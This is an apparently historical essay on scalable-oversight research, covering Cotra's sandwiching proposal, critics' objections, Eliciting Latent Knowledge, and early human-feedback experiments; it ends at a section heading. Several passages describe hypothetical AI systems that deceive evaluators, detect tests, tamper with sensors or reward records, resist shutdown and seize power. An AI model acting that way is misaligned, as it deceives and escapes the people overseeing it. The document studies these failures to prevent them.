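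The rule in step 2 makes the problem hard. Alignment researcher John Wentworth thought many readers would miss it, and spelled out in a comment that the experts, and any data from them, must be "completely and totally absent from the training process". Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized it more. A company that wanted a good translator would just hire French speakers, but once a model surpasses every expert, there will be no one qualified to hire. If fluent speakers corrected even a few hundred translations in step 2, a good result might be due to their corrections, and researchers would learn little about how to supervise a model that surpasses every expert.

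Expert knowledge can also leak in through grading. If researchers try fifty methods and keep the one the graders like best, the graders have helped choose the method. Fluent speakers wrote most of the text from which the model first learned French, but the rule doesn't cover that text. Sandwiching therefore tests whether non-experts can bring out knowledge a model already has.

Cotra acknowledged that the models of 2021 might be too weak to give evaluators much help. She thought that, if so, researchers should continue simpler human feedback projects and watch for a chance to go further.

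### Models better than every expert

Sandwiching requires experts who are better than the model, and many experts were still better than GPT-3. If a model picked stocks better than any analyst, nobody could grade it this way. Cotra expected methods that had worked in sandwiching to have a good chance of working on such models too. If they had succeeded in many subjects and with evaluators of varying skill, she saw no particular reason for them to fail just as a model went from slightly worse than the best expert to slightly better. Researchers could perhaps do most of the development while experts could still check the results.

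She also suggested some checks for models beyond that point. Researchers could give the same AI assistance to top hedge fund analysts and to ordinary people, and have each group train a stock-picking model. With good enough assistance, a person's own expertise should hardly matter, so the two models should behave alike. Agreement would be encouraging, but it might also result from a flaw in the assistance that misled both groups. Researchers could also compare the model with one trained in hindsight on which stocks actually rose over the following year. Or they might build tools that help Go professionals learn from the inner workings of AlphaGo Zero, and later give analysts similar tools to use on the stock-picking model.

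Cotra proposed using hindsight only as a check during research. She thought depending entirely on outcomes for training would be "scary", because a much more capable AI could compromise the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them. Eventually people might not even be able to tell whether an outcome was acceptable. Christiano's story, published a month later in April 2021, ends with machines compromising cameras and sensors in this way.

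It may be hard to tell even when an AI goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* contrasts self-driving cars, whose safety people can measure by counting accidents, with work that has no objective measure and that even the best people do far from perfectly. On such work, as an AI approaches the level of top experts, people often can no longer tell whether it is better than they are. Developers can still improve their models, but they can't measure how capable the models are. Cotra's methods might continue to work past this point, but no one could confirm it.

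### How the work might reduce risk

Cotra's main argument was that engineers usually make progress by building prototypes, and that alignment researchers could do the same by practicing on models too weak to cause a catastrophe. She described three ways this might reduce the risk from advanced AI.

The first was practical know-how, such as how to select and train evaluators, word questions for them, and combine their answers. Cotra expected people to develop most of this anyway, but thought getting it sooner could matter a lot if powerful AI arrived quickly.

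The second was that people would have better help before the most powerful systems arrived. If researchers brought out what each generation of models could do on fuzzy tasks, people would get more trustworthy forecasts, policy advice and research assistance. Cotra wrote that people pursuing easily measured goals, "like clicks or money", would then have less of an advantage over people pursuing goals that are hard to measure, such as scientific research. This was where she came closest to Part I of "What failure looks like", in which Christiano expected machine learning to increase that advantage.

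The third benefit was that the work might produce a lasting solution to alignment, or show whether existing proposals such as amplification worked. Cotra guessed that testing long-term solutions accounted for between a third and three quarters of the total value. Some people she had talked to gave it a higher share because they expected the other benefits anyway.

The measurement worry was a small part of Cotra's case for aligning narrowly superhuman models, which did not depend on it. It had a larger role in her later request for research proposals, *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, which began with a warning much like Christiano's that a capable model trained to maximize profits might resort to theft or tamper with the instruments that measure its success.

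Human feedback would help because evaluators could penalize blatant theft, but they might approve financial contracts that amounted to theft in ways too complicated for them to follow. If they instead penalized everything they didn't understand, their model would be less useful, and models trained on profits might outcompete it. Cotra asked for methods that avoid both outcomes. She suggested questions much like sandwiching, such as how people who don't know economics could train a model to explain it accurately, or how people could supervise translation into a language they don't understand. She also suggested training a model on judgments people make after one minute, ten minutes and an hour of thought, then testing whether it could match the judgments they reach after five hours.

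### The objections Cotra answered

One objection was that the work doesn't address the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well because it knows it is in training and then causes great harm once it is free to. A model that is merely better than online workers at giving medical advice may never do this. Cotra called this gap a weakness of her suggestions, but said that no other line of research she considered equally practical tackled the problem directly. She also thought that a significant part of the total risk came from more ordinary failures, and expected small deceptions to appear before serious ones, which would give researchers something to study. This last reply assumes that people will notice the small deceptions, and that training a model to stop them won't just make it better at hiding them.

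The work also looks much like ordinary product development, since companies want useful models too. Cotra agreed that the two overlap, but thought a company would usually choose the easiest profitable task, make the model larger, and use tricks that suit one product. It would also hire the best evaluators it could find, which isn't allowed in sandwiching. She thought the difference in motive had already mattered. Christiano had led the 2020 work on summaries because he was worried about long-term risk, and she thought it reasonably likely that without him nobody would have published a similar paper for another year or more. A commenter from OpenAI wrote that her proposal was similar to what the company was doing, "largely thanks to Paul's influence".

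Useful models might also attract more money to AI and lead to dangerous systems sooner. Cotra estimated that the world spent about 100 times as much on AI as on this kind of research. To speed up AI by the same proportion as the research, each extra dollar spent on the research would have to attract about $100 of other investment, at a time when investors were already enthusiastic. She conceded that an exciting demonstration is more likely to attract investors than a written argument. Ben Pace, who featured the post on the forum, wasn't reassured by the ratio, because he thought people worried about AI risk had sometimes had effects 100 times out of proportion to their numbers. He still considered the proposal one of the most careful he had seen.

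Cotra also raised and answered the objection that researchers should concentrate on preventing bad behavior, such as lies or racist slurs. She wanted more of that work too, but noted that many academics already studied reliability and that people can usually recognize a slur. She expected the problems most like those of advanced AI to appear when researchers try to get excellent work out of a model on tasks they can't easily judge.

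### Comments from Yudkowsky and Hubinger

Before publishing, Cotra showed a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment. Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field, and his comments were much more positive than she had expected. He agreed with her description of his view as "cautious relative optimism" about the proposal, compared with other alignment work outside his institute.

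Yudkowsky liked the health example because it showed how little people understood about GPT-3, which he considered a bigger problem. GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make GPT-3 apply it. If people still understood so little about AI by the time it became superhuman, he wrote, everyone would die. He therefore had more hope for research into models' inner workings than for new ways of influencing models from outside, such as giving feedback on their answers.

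He regarded sandwiching as a separate and in some ways more ambitious project, a way to study how to keep a capable system from fooling people. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it worked. This would work only if the researchers didn't try too many times or use too capable a system.

Yudkowsky was most worried about the step from sandwiching to models better than every expert. A method might work only because the model couldn't yet predict human psychology in detail, because training had optimized it only lightly, or because the world stayed the same between training and testing. A much more capable AI could break all of these conditions at once, and its own actions might change the world it had trained on. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list such conditions whenever they reported a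 success. Cotra had argued that a small gain in ability at one task was unlikely to break a method. Yudkowsky countered that other abilities might defeat the method, and that these could improve without anyone measuring them.

Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper on inner alignment, wanted people to work directly on getting models to tell everything they know. He thought that making GPT-3 give good medical advice would take a lot of engineering specific to medicine, which would teach researchers little about alignment. Cotra worried that a slogan about honesty would lead people to correct lies that anyone could spot. The slogan would also leave out projects such as having non-programmers train a model to write better code, or poor writers train it to write a good mystery story. Hubinger said this made him more convinced that her proposal was a good idea, though he still expected "a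 lot of useless product engineering". They agreed that OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries was a good example of what they both wanted.

He also thought that if a model is feigning good behavior and already trying to trick the tools people use to inspect it, "we've already lost". He hoped instead that such tools would help people understand training well enough to keep it from producing a deceptive model.

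Their discussion led Cotra to add a section on why researchers shouldn't simply test an existing long-term proposal, such as Christiano's. She wrote that few people understood his ideas well enough to design good experiments, and that the ideas might look quite different within a year or two. Christiano considered the kind of work she proposed among the best that large numbers of people could do, though he thought his own time was better spent on theory.

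### Wentworth's prediction

In the comments, Wentworth applied the phrase "you get what you can measure" to the proposal. He thought the most likely failure was a system designed to look good to its supervisors without being good. His example was someone who asks an AI to design a fusion power generator but doesn't think to ask whether anyone could turn it into a bomb. The design could have a satisfactory answer to every question the person asks and still be a disaster.

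He wrote that any project that measured its success entirely by human feedback was therefore "completely and totally doomed". He thought such projects would also produce the most impressive demonstrations, because training would optimize their results to look good to people, including engineers and investors.

He exempted sandwiching, which he found the most promising idea in the proposal, because people with more expertise check the result. But he thought there was an 80 percent chance that nobody could solve it in a way that works across subjects without major conceptual progress on outer alignment. He still thought it worth attempting, since a failure might lead to some of that progress.

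Cotra agreed that results that only look good were a major problem, but thought work on sandwiching might produce the missing ideas as well as show that they were needed. She also expected a real success to impress machine learning researchers more than ordinary human feedback would. Wentworth replied that it is much easier to make something impressive than to solve a hard problem, so most impressive results would probably avoid the hard part. Cotra answered that so few people had worked on the problem that it could be anything from "pretty easy" to "very hard".

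Wentworth thought there was already plenty of evidence, because people face similar problems all the time. A business owner who needs a contract knows what it should achieve but not much law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. An owner who is also an expert in contract law usually gets a much better contract. In this analogy, the lawyer is the model, the ordinary owner is the non-expert evaluator, and the owner who knows the law is the expert. People have had centuries to find a way for the ordinary owner to do as well, and Wentworth didn't think they had. He had seen the same thing with product designers who can't program, and with customers who know nothing about mortgages and rely on a well-meaning salesman.

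The analogy is good evidence that honest advice isn't enough, since even a lawyer who wants to help doesn't close the gap between the owner and the expert. It is weaker evidence about AI, because no business owner can have a hundred lawyers check every clause or train a lawyer on thousands of practice contracts. Shah made the related point that an owner who spent a year studying the relevant law might do as well as the expert. That would be too much work for a single contract, but many copies of an AI might do the same amount of thinking cheaply, as in iterated amplification.

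Cotra illustrated this with the choice of where to buy a house. One person with plenty of time could visit every neighborhood in hundreds of cities. Alternatively, many copies could each study one aspect of one neighborhood, such as its safety or its prices, and report to other copies that compare whole neighborhoods. Wentworth observed that this assumes the problem can be split into parts, and Cotra agreed. Christiano wrote that if all went well, the copies would be like one person thinking for a long time, but "We don't know if all will go well." House-hunting is easy to divide, but the copies might never investigate the bomb in Wentworth's example, because someone has to think of the question first.

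Another commenter thought Wentworth's warning was too broad. They argued that if an AI invented a room-temperature superconductor that looked good but didn't work, a laboratory would soon find out. The commenter accepted that the danger was greater in biology, and greater still for questions about society.

### When people disagree about values

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that sandwiching treats the experts' opinion as the right answer. That makes sense for translation, but people can disagree about values without anyone being mistaken. Suppose the non-experts mostly oppose abortion and the experts mostly support abortion rights. A successful method would turn the non-experts' feedback into a model that agrees with the experts, and it's hard to see why the non-experts should accept that. If the same method took the experts' feedback and arrived at a view that horrified them,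 they would have to decide whether to trust the method or their own judgment. Steiner concluded that sandwiching was the wrong approach to moral questions.

Cotra thought the difficulty of a task depended more on whether evaluators could tell what was going on than on whether it involved morality. Wentworth replied that the values that matter most for safety are ones nobody argues about, such as not flooding a room to fill a cauldron. In his view, if an AI's remaining problems were about abortion or how much to give to charity, people would already have avoided the worst outcomes. He thought aligning AI with one person chosen at random would probably turn out reasonably well. Steiner answered that training a language model to discuss moral questions well wouldn't make it safe, and Wentworth agreed.

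Wentworth's reply is about avoiding catastrophe, but Steiner's objection still limits where sandwiching works as a test. Graders can agree on whether a program runs or whether a French sentence means the same as an English one, but they may disagree about what makes good economic policy, or even about what belongs in a summary, as OpenAI's labelers did with the post about the wedding dress. When graders disagree, the result depends on which experts the researchers choose.

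### Cotra's 2022 argument about human feedback

In July 2022, Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that ordinary human feedback could lead to AI systems seizing power from people. She considered this more likely than not if three assumptions held:

- AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can.
- Training larger models with human feedback on many different tasks is enough to produce AI that can do scientific research on its own.
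- Companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

She didn't claim that the first and third were true. She wanted to work out what would happen without special precautions, so that people could see what the precautions had to achieve.

In Cotra's scenario, the company Magma trains a model called Alex on tasks ranging from mathematics to business advice, and rewards it largely according to how people rate its work. By the end of training, Alex can make long-term plans and understands how its training works, including the psychology of its evaluators. Cotra compared Alex to a young lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work will affect a promotion.

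Such a model would often get more reward by pleasing its evaluators than by doing what they intend. If they hold a false belief, agreeing with them earns a better rating than correcting them. In the 1400s, a model trained by the Catholic Church would have lost reward for reporting that the Earth goes around the Sun. A model that runs a supply chain might get good ratings for improving its daily efficiency while evaluators miss that it has become more vulnerable to rare shortages. Cotra called this behavior "playing the training game". Students and politicians do similar things without catastrophic results, and she didn't expect it to do much harm in the laboratory. She worried about what a model that had learned to behave this way would do with more power.

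Simple fixes would change how Alex plays the game but would not remove the incentive to play it. If Magma hired more thoughtful evaluators, Alex would gain by manipulating them. If Magma set traps to catch bad behavior, Alex would gain by working out which situations were traps. Being straightforwardly honest would earn as much reward as playing the game only if Alex could never tell during training that dishonesty would earn more.

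Magma then has a huge number of copies of Alex do research. Science moves so fast that people can no longer follow what the copies are doing and have to reward them based on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off. The scenario now resembles Part I of "What failure looks like", except that Alex understands the situation and plans accordingly. Once the copies are powerful enough, they could get the most reward by taking over the computers that record it, or by faking everything people see. Cotra thought they would probably seek control even if training had given them some other goal, because people could otherwise shut them down or retrain them. Catching and punishing an early attempt might only teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

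The argument depends on what training produces, the question Christiano and Ngo had left open. Some people had suggested to Cotra that honesty or obedience might be an especially simple strategy for training to find, even if it earned slightly less reward. She found this unconvincing but said she wasn't confident in her own conclusion. She also pointed out that experience might not settle the matter, because a model that passes every safety test could be safe or could be good at recognizing what its testers want to see.

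Cotra limited the argument to training methods that companies already used. She left out advanced versions of amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling that would let human supervision keep up with AI, so that a model could never find a way to deceive its evaluators. She saw no strong evidence yet that supervision could keep up this well, and thought the methods would carry their own risks. She also left out methods that give feedback on a model's internal computation as well as its behavior.

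A reader asked Cotra whether she had changed her mind since 2021, because some of the projects she had recommended looked like the training she was now warning about. She replied that she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching". She had deliberately analyzed naive methods, and thought that carefully designed versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling could make a significant difference, which researchers could test using sandwiching.

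## 2021–2022: Which organizations adopted the ideas, and why

When Cotra published her proposal in March 2021, a team at OpenAI was already training models on tasks that people can't easily judge. Christiano, who led the team, described its work in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, a job advertisement from early October 2020. By the end of 2022, similar work had begun or grown at a funder, two nonprofits, a university and a new AI company. Only some of this work came after the warnings about measurement, so the warnings could not have caused all of it.

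### OpenAI

Christiano's team spent about 60 percent of its effort on tasks too hard for people to evaluate. Most of that work was training models to summarize texts longer than the team's labelers had time to read, which led to the book project of 2021. Another 20 percent went into making OpenAI's commercial version of GPT-3 more helpful. The rest went into theory and into debates between people. Christiano wrote that the biggest open question was whether evaluators could use "knowledge" that a model had acquired in training. Five months later, Cotra built her proposal around the same question, with GPT-3's medical knowledge as her example.

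Leike, who led the recursive reward modeling paper, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time to start the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI was already using weaker models to help people supervise stronger ones, so Leike's arrival can't explain why it began this work, but it helps explain why the company later described its plans in his terms.

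On August 24, 2022, Leike and two colleagues set out those plans in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). The approach had three parts:

1. Train AI systems using human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

The second part was meant for work that people can't judge without help. OpenAI named debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as possible methods, and said its main direction was based on recursive reward modeling. It had adopted the idea as policy four years after DeepMind's paper, but had tried only parts of it, such as the book summaries and the AI-written critiques.

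The third part of OpenAI's plan relied on the assumption that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help. People would gradually shift from doing the research to reviewing the AI's work. OpenAI expected this to succeed even without fundamentally new ideas about alignment.

In 2023, Leike told Filan how such a system might work. People would give it small tasks, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiment, so it wouldn't need to pursue a research program lasting several years. They would reward a suggestion if it looked better than anything they could have thought of. Training the system this way might make it less capable than rewarding it for the eventual results would. Leike thought OpenAI could accept that loss because an automated researcher used inside the company, unlike a chatbot, wouldn't have to compete with rival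 products.

Filan objected that choosing a good next experiment requires keeping the larger goal in mind. Leike replied that people could describe the goal to the system without training it on whether the goal was eventually reached. This avoids a four-year wait for feedback, but it makes training depend heavily on which suggestions look good to the people judging them. If the evaluators share a mistaken idea about which experiments matter, the system will earn more reward by following that idea than by correcting it.

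Some critics thought OpenAI had not taken the danger of optimizing what people can measure seriously enough. In 2022, Wentworth complained that the company was ignoring a class of failures in which everything looks fine early on and goes wrong later, and that training on human feedback favors systems that hide these failures. An OpenAI employee answered that the company's leaders knew most of these arguments but had reached different conclusions. The employee estimated that roughly 30 of the company's researchers worked on alignment and about 100 on making AI more capable.

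OpenAI expanded its plan in July 2023, promising 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

### Open Philanthropy

In her March 2021 proposal, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy was not seeking grant applications on the topic. When Ngo asked why, she explained that Open Philanthropy hadn't decided whether actively promoting this research was a better use of its time and money than the alternatives. She added that discussion of the post would inform the decision.

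By late October, Open Philanthropy was asking for proposals on four technical topics: enhancing human feedback, interpretability, measuring risks, and truthful AI. Cotra described the first in her part of the request. A newsletter announcing the request on October 28 linked to her March post.

This is the clearest case of a published argument leading to an organization's decision. Cotra made the argument, said it would inform the decision, and then helped write the request. The case also most clearly connects the measurement worry to an offer of money, because her part of the request opened with that worry. But she worked inside the organization and could have made the same argument to her colleagues without publishing anything.

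Cotra's post also gave practical reasons for funding this research. Funders and reviewers could judge an experiment on a language model more easily than a theoretical argument, and its results might impress machine learning researchers who paid little attention to existential risk. Cotra thought a good software engineer could learn the skills for this work in six to twelve months. She hoped the field could eventually make up a constant share of all machine learning work, perhaps 1 or 5 percent. A funder might find these reasons persuasive even if it doubted that AI would optimize the wrong measurements.

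### The Alignment Research Center

In December 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center's first report. They asked how to get an AI to reveal what it knows when nobody can check its answers. Getting GPT-3 to reveal its medical knowledge was a practical version of this problem, although a doctor could still check its advice.

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's locks, traps and other devices are too complicated for people to operate. A model called the predictor predicts what the cameras would show after different sequences of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video they rate highest.

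Suppose one sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, so people give it a high rating. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor may have had to compute what the thief would do. If so, its internal calculations include the fact that the diamond is gone, even though the video doesn't show it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted to train another model, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People could train it on cases where they already knew the answer. However, two very different reporters would do equally well:

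- The direct translator works out what the predictor knows and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

Let z be the predictor's internal state and v the video. The direct translator answers f(z), and the human simulator answers g(v). The two answers agree whenever people understand what happened, so both reporters would get a perfect score however many such cases are used, and people couldn't tell from the scores which reporter training had produced. The reporters disagree about the picture of the diamond, but people can't use that case to tell them apart because people don't know that the diamond is gone. If people included the case by mistake, they would label the diamond safe and reward the human simulator.

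The researchers looked for a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator. They would propose a method, then try to imagine a plausible way for it to fail. For instance, developers might penalize reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person requires a lot of it. But the predictor might represent the vault in terms so unlike human concepts that translating them would require even more computation. Developers could also have AI help people label harder cases. The human simulator could then learn to predict what people with that help would believe, and would still be wrong wherever the help was not enough.

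Every method in the report failed in at least one imagined scenario. The researchers were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so this doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The failures do reveal a weakness in using AI to help with evaluation. If the helper in recursive reward modeling has only learned to report what its user would believe anyway, it will seem accurate on everything the user can check and be useless on the rest.

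The example resembles the planner in Christiano's 2018 essay "An unaligned benchmark", so he had this problem in mind before he published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. The 2021 report, which Cotra co-authored, developed his concern into a research problem.

### Ought, New York University and Anthropic

Ought, a nonprofit with Christiano on its board, tested whether people could solve hard problems by dividing the reasoning among many workers who each saw only a small part. In one set of experiments, programmers took turns working on a problem for ten minutes each, relying on notes from those before them. Amplification depends on this kind of division of labor, and Ought could study it by using people before language models could do the work.

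By March 2021, Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant based on GPT-3. Someone from Ought commented on Cotra's post that the work it proposed was "exactly what Ought is doing". Ought did have to turn GPT-3's general knowledge into good help on a particular subject. But Elicit's users were researchers, who might know their subject much better than GPT-3 did, so their feedback could improve the product without showing whether non-experts can supervise a model that knows more than they do.

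Samuel Bowman's research group at New York University took up that question more directly. Posts about the group's work on debate, in April 2022, and on "artificial sandwiching", in July 2022, linked to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker language model takes the place of the non-expert people. This makes experiments cheaper and easier to repeat, but it can't show how people would respond to a persuasive mistake.

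People who left OpenAI around the end of 2020 founded Anthropic. One of them, Dario Amodei, had co-written the 2016 paper on scalable oversight and the 2018 papers on amplification and debate. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, commented on a draft of Cotra's post. In November 2022, Bowman, Kaplan and others at Anthropic published a sandwiching experiment with human participants. Of the seven people on OpenAI's human feedback team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none were at Anthropic.

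The NYU and Anthropic experiments have the best-documented connection to Cotra's proposal. They used her term for the method, the NYU posts linked to her post, and a co-author of Anthropic's paper had read it before publication. The influence of Christiano's 2019 essay is harder to establish.

### What the dates and links show

Paul Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" can't have inspired recursive reward modeling, because DeepMind published that proposal four months earlier. Christiano wrote in the essay that none of its concerns were novel.

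*What failure looks like* could have influenced Cotra, who published her post two years later, in March 2021, but she credited conversations and other people's similar ideas. The forum lists well over 200 posts and comments that link to *What failure looks like*. Cotra's post isn't among them, and neither are the two NYU posts that linked to her work.

The missing link is modest evidence that Cotra didn't treat the essay as the source of her proposal. But the list might not include links to copies of the essay on other sites, and she could have drawn on the essay without linking to it. Where her post comes close to the essay's argument, she could also have heard that argument from Christiano in person.

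Christiano did use the essay to explain OpenAI's work. In the discussion of his October 2020 job advertisement, a reader asked why models like GPT-3 might pose an existential risk. Christiano linked to a post he had written the year before to explain his concerns, and said he wished he had better writing to refer people to. The forum's list includes comments posted on the advertisement that week that link to *What failure looks like*.

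The head of the team pointed potential recruits to the essay as an account of the danger that motivated the team's work. This is the best direct evidence connecting the essay with the research. It shows that the two had the same motive, but not that writing the essay gave Christiano that motive. He had been working on human feedback since at least 2017.

The essay may have had more influence on people who entered the field later. The curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course for newcomers, linked to it in October 2021. Open Philanthropy linked to it in February 2025, in a list of technical safety research it wanted to fund. These links show that people still found the essay useful, but both came after OpenAI had begun its work and Cotra had written her proposal.

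A link also doesn't show which part of the essay a reader found convincing. One forum reviewer thought Part II, about AI systems that seek influence, was an especially good description of the kind of outcome the reviewer was trying to prevent. The essay's value to that reviewer had little to do with measurement, so counting every link as evidence for Part I would overstate its influence.

### Shared people

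The organizations that took up this research had texts in common, and Christiano had a role at four of them. In 2021, Filan introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a board member of Ought and a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. Christiano had also led the relevant team at OpenAI until early that year.

Other people also connected these organizations. Leike and Christiano had co-written the 2017 paper on human comparisons before Leike moved to OpenAI. Amodei had written papers with both of them before co-founding Anthropic. Cotra thanked eleven people for comments on her draft, including Christiano, Kaplan, Shah, and several people who worked or had worked at Open Philanthropy. An idea could reach most of these organizations through a few conversations, without anyone having to read a published essay.

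The OpenAI commenter's remark about "Paul's influence" fits this account. It concerns Christiano's influence as a colleague and doesn't mention anything he wrote. The remark is only one person's opinion, in a brief comment praising the post, but the October 2020 advertisement supports it. The advertisement describes work that Christiano was in charge of and that was under way before Cotra's post appeared.

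The overlap in people would also explain why similar projects had different technical names. OpenAI researchers could describe the book project as amplification or recursive reward modeling. Cotra called for sandwiching, and the Alignment Research Center wanted to elicit latent knowledge. All of them addressed how people could supervise models that knew more or could do more than their supervisors. Someone who had worked with Christiano could recognize this shared problem even when the methods were very different.

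Christiano did not direct all of this work. He believed DeepMind's researchers had arrived at recursive reward modeling mostly independently, and Bowman's group developed its own version of sandwiching. The OpenAI employee who described the company's approach in 2022 thought its leaders left most decisions about specific research directions to the researchers. Where researchers had that freedom, hiring a few people who shared a concern could change what a company studied, even if the company never formally decided to adopt that concern.

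### What GPT-3 made possible

The concern was several years old by 2020, so the overlap in people between organizations doesn't fully explain why the experiments began when they did. In 2019, Leike knew of few tasks suitable for testing recursive reward modeling. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, made such tasks easier to find because it could generate text about medicine, law and programming.

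Cotra likewise wrote that until about 2019, researchers had hardly any models that could outperform people on fuzzy tasks, and that most alignment researchers had settled on their agendas before then. She thought many of them hadn't considered this kind of work because it had only just become possible. Her own proposal makes little sense without a model like GPT-3.

Christiano gave a similar reason in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. He thought researchers could use GPT-3 to work on important alignment problems without relying on speculative analogies, because it was similar enough to the general AI that developers might build with existing methods. Researchers could now take ideas he had tested on toy problems in 2018 and try them on text that people cared about.

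Access to GPT-3 made such an experiment possible in 2021, but researchers still needed a reason to run it. Most people who used the model wanted to build products or find out what it could do, and Cotra's rule against expert help made good results harder to get.

### Commercial demand for human feedback

OpenAI also had a financial reason to work on alignment. Its customers wanted GPT-3 to carry out their requests, but when someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests. Christiano told potential recruits that GPT-3's misalignment mattered to OpenAI's "bottom line", because customers would prefer a system that tried to help them.

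OpenAI's solution was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labelers wrote examples of good responses for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the model's responses. The researchers used these rankings much as they had used comparisons of summaries in 2020. Many of the requests that the labelers and the model answered came from people who had used earlier versions of InstructGPT through OpenAI's website.

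The method improved the model without making it larger. Labelers preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. InstructGPT was also better at following explicit instructions, such as length limits. For a company selling access to its models, human feedback had become a cheap way to make them more useful.

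Some researchers had developed InstructGPT's training method to avoid flawed measurements, and it produced a better product partly by giving up a little performance on standard ones. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2022) explained the model's commercial appeal in *Fortune*. InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic language tests, but it was safer and more trustworthy. Kahn thought most businesses would care more about safety and trustworthiness once a model was good enough for their purposes. He concluded that academic tests might be a poor proxy for what businesses wanted.

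InstructGPT has a documented connection to DeepMind's 2018 proposal. Ouyang and colleagues cited Leike and colleagues for the aim of training models to act as the user intends, and Leike and Christiano both co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. But the product used ordinary reward modeling, so OpenAI had adopted the part of the proposal that was ready to use and left the recursive part for research.

Human feedback soon became standard across the industry, including in OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Commercial demand can explain much of that adoption without appealing to existential risk. It is a weaker explanation for why companies also studied tasks that their evaluators couldn't judge. As Cotra had pointed out, a company that only wants a better product can hire the best evaluators it can find.

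Research after Cotra's post fits this distinction. About 20 months later, a forum reviewer found many people using human feedback to train language models for various purposes, but little work on sandwiching. The main follow-up the reviewer knew of was by Bowman's group. The reviewer suspected that researchers were reluctant to handicap their models for the sake of deeper understanding. If the warnings had been the main reason human feedback grew, sandwiching should have grown with it, since it was the version designed for the problem they described.

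Leike also later distinguished the commercial method from the longer-term research. In 2023, he told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that OpenAI didn't think human feedback would scale to much more capable systems. He explained to Filan that the method assumes people understand in detail what the system is doing. If millions of AI workers were doing research, people couldn't examine all of it and would miss important mistakes. This is close to Christiano's argument that people would lose the ability to judge what AI was doing, although Leike reached his conclusion by considering how his own training method would fail.

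Leike called scalable oversight a natural continuation of human feedback, and counted debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as examples of it. His account suggests that a researcher could come to the problem through engineering alone, without reading Christiano's essay about what might happen to society if nobody solved it. Someone who has trained a model on human judgments, and expects models to improve, will eventually ask what happens when those judgments are no longer good enough.

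## 2022 onward: Sandwiching experiments and their results

By 2022, researchers had proposed several ways for AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, but had hardly tested them on people. In experiments that year, researchers gave people critiques from a model, arguments for opposing answers, or a chat assistant. They checked the results against known answers or flaws they had planted, so they could tell whether people had become more accurate or only more confident.

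### Critiques written by a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. The experiment made Leike, a co-author, more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

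Labelers had to find as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. Labelers with critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. For summaries the model wrote, labelers working alone found a flaw 54 percent of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Those with critiques found a flaw 78 percent of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. Training a model on the unassisted ratings would have rewarded it for summaries with flaws that labelers had missed.

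To check whether labelers had simply believed bad critiques, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw and to record what it was. Labelers found the flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent with critiques, so even with help they missed more than half. The people who wrote these summaries judged 71 percent of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73 percent for labelers working alone.

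A critique can only help if the model puts what it has detected into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models do this by having a model write two summaries and comparing two methods of choosing the better one. One method used the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to be flawed. The other had the model critique each summary and asked people how serious the problems were. The model's estimates led to better choices, and the difference did not shrink with larger models. The models therefore seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out.

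This resembles the central problem of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", but the evidence is mixed. The researchers found the same gap on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than estimates on addition and on a reading test. On summaries, the model may also have based its estimates on clues that would not appear in a critique, such as a writing style it associated with weaker labelers.

Labelers needed ten minutes at most for each summary, and they could have found many of the flaws by reading more carefully. The experiment showed that AI can make evaluators more thorough, but not that it can help them judge a subject they don't understand.

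### Short debates about stories

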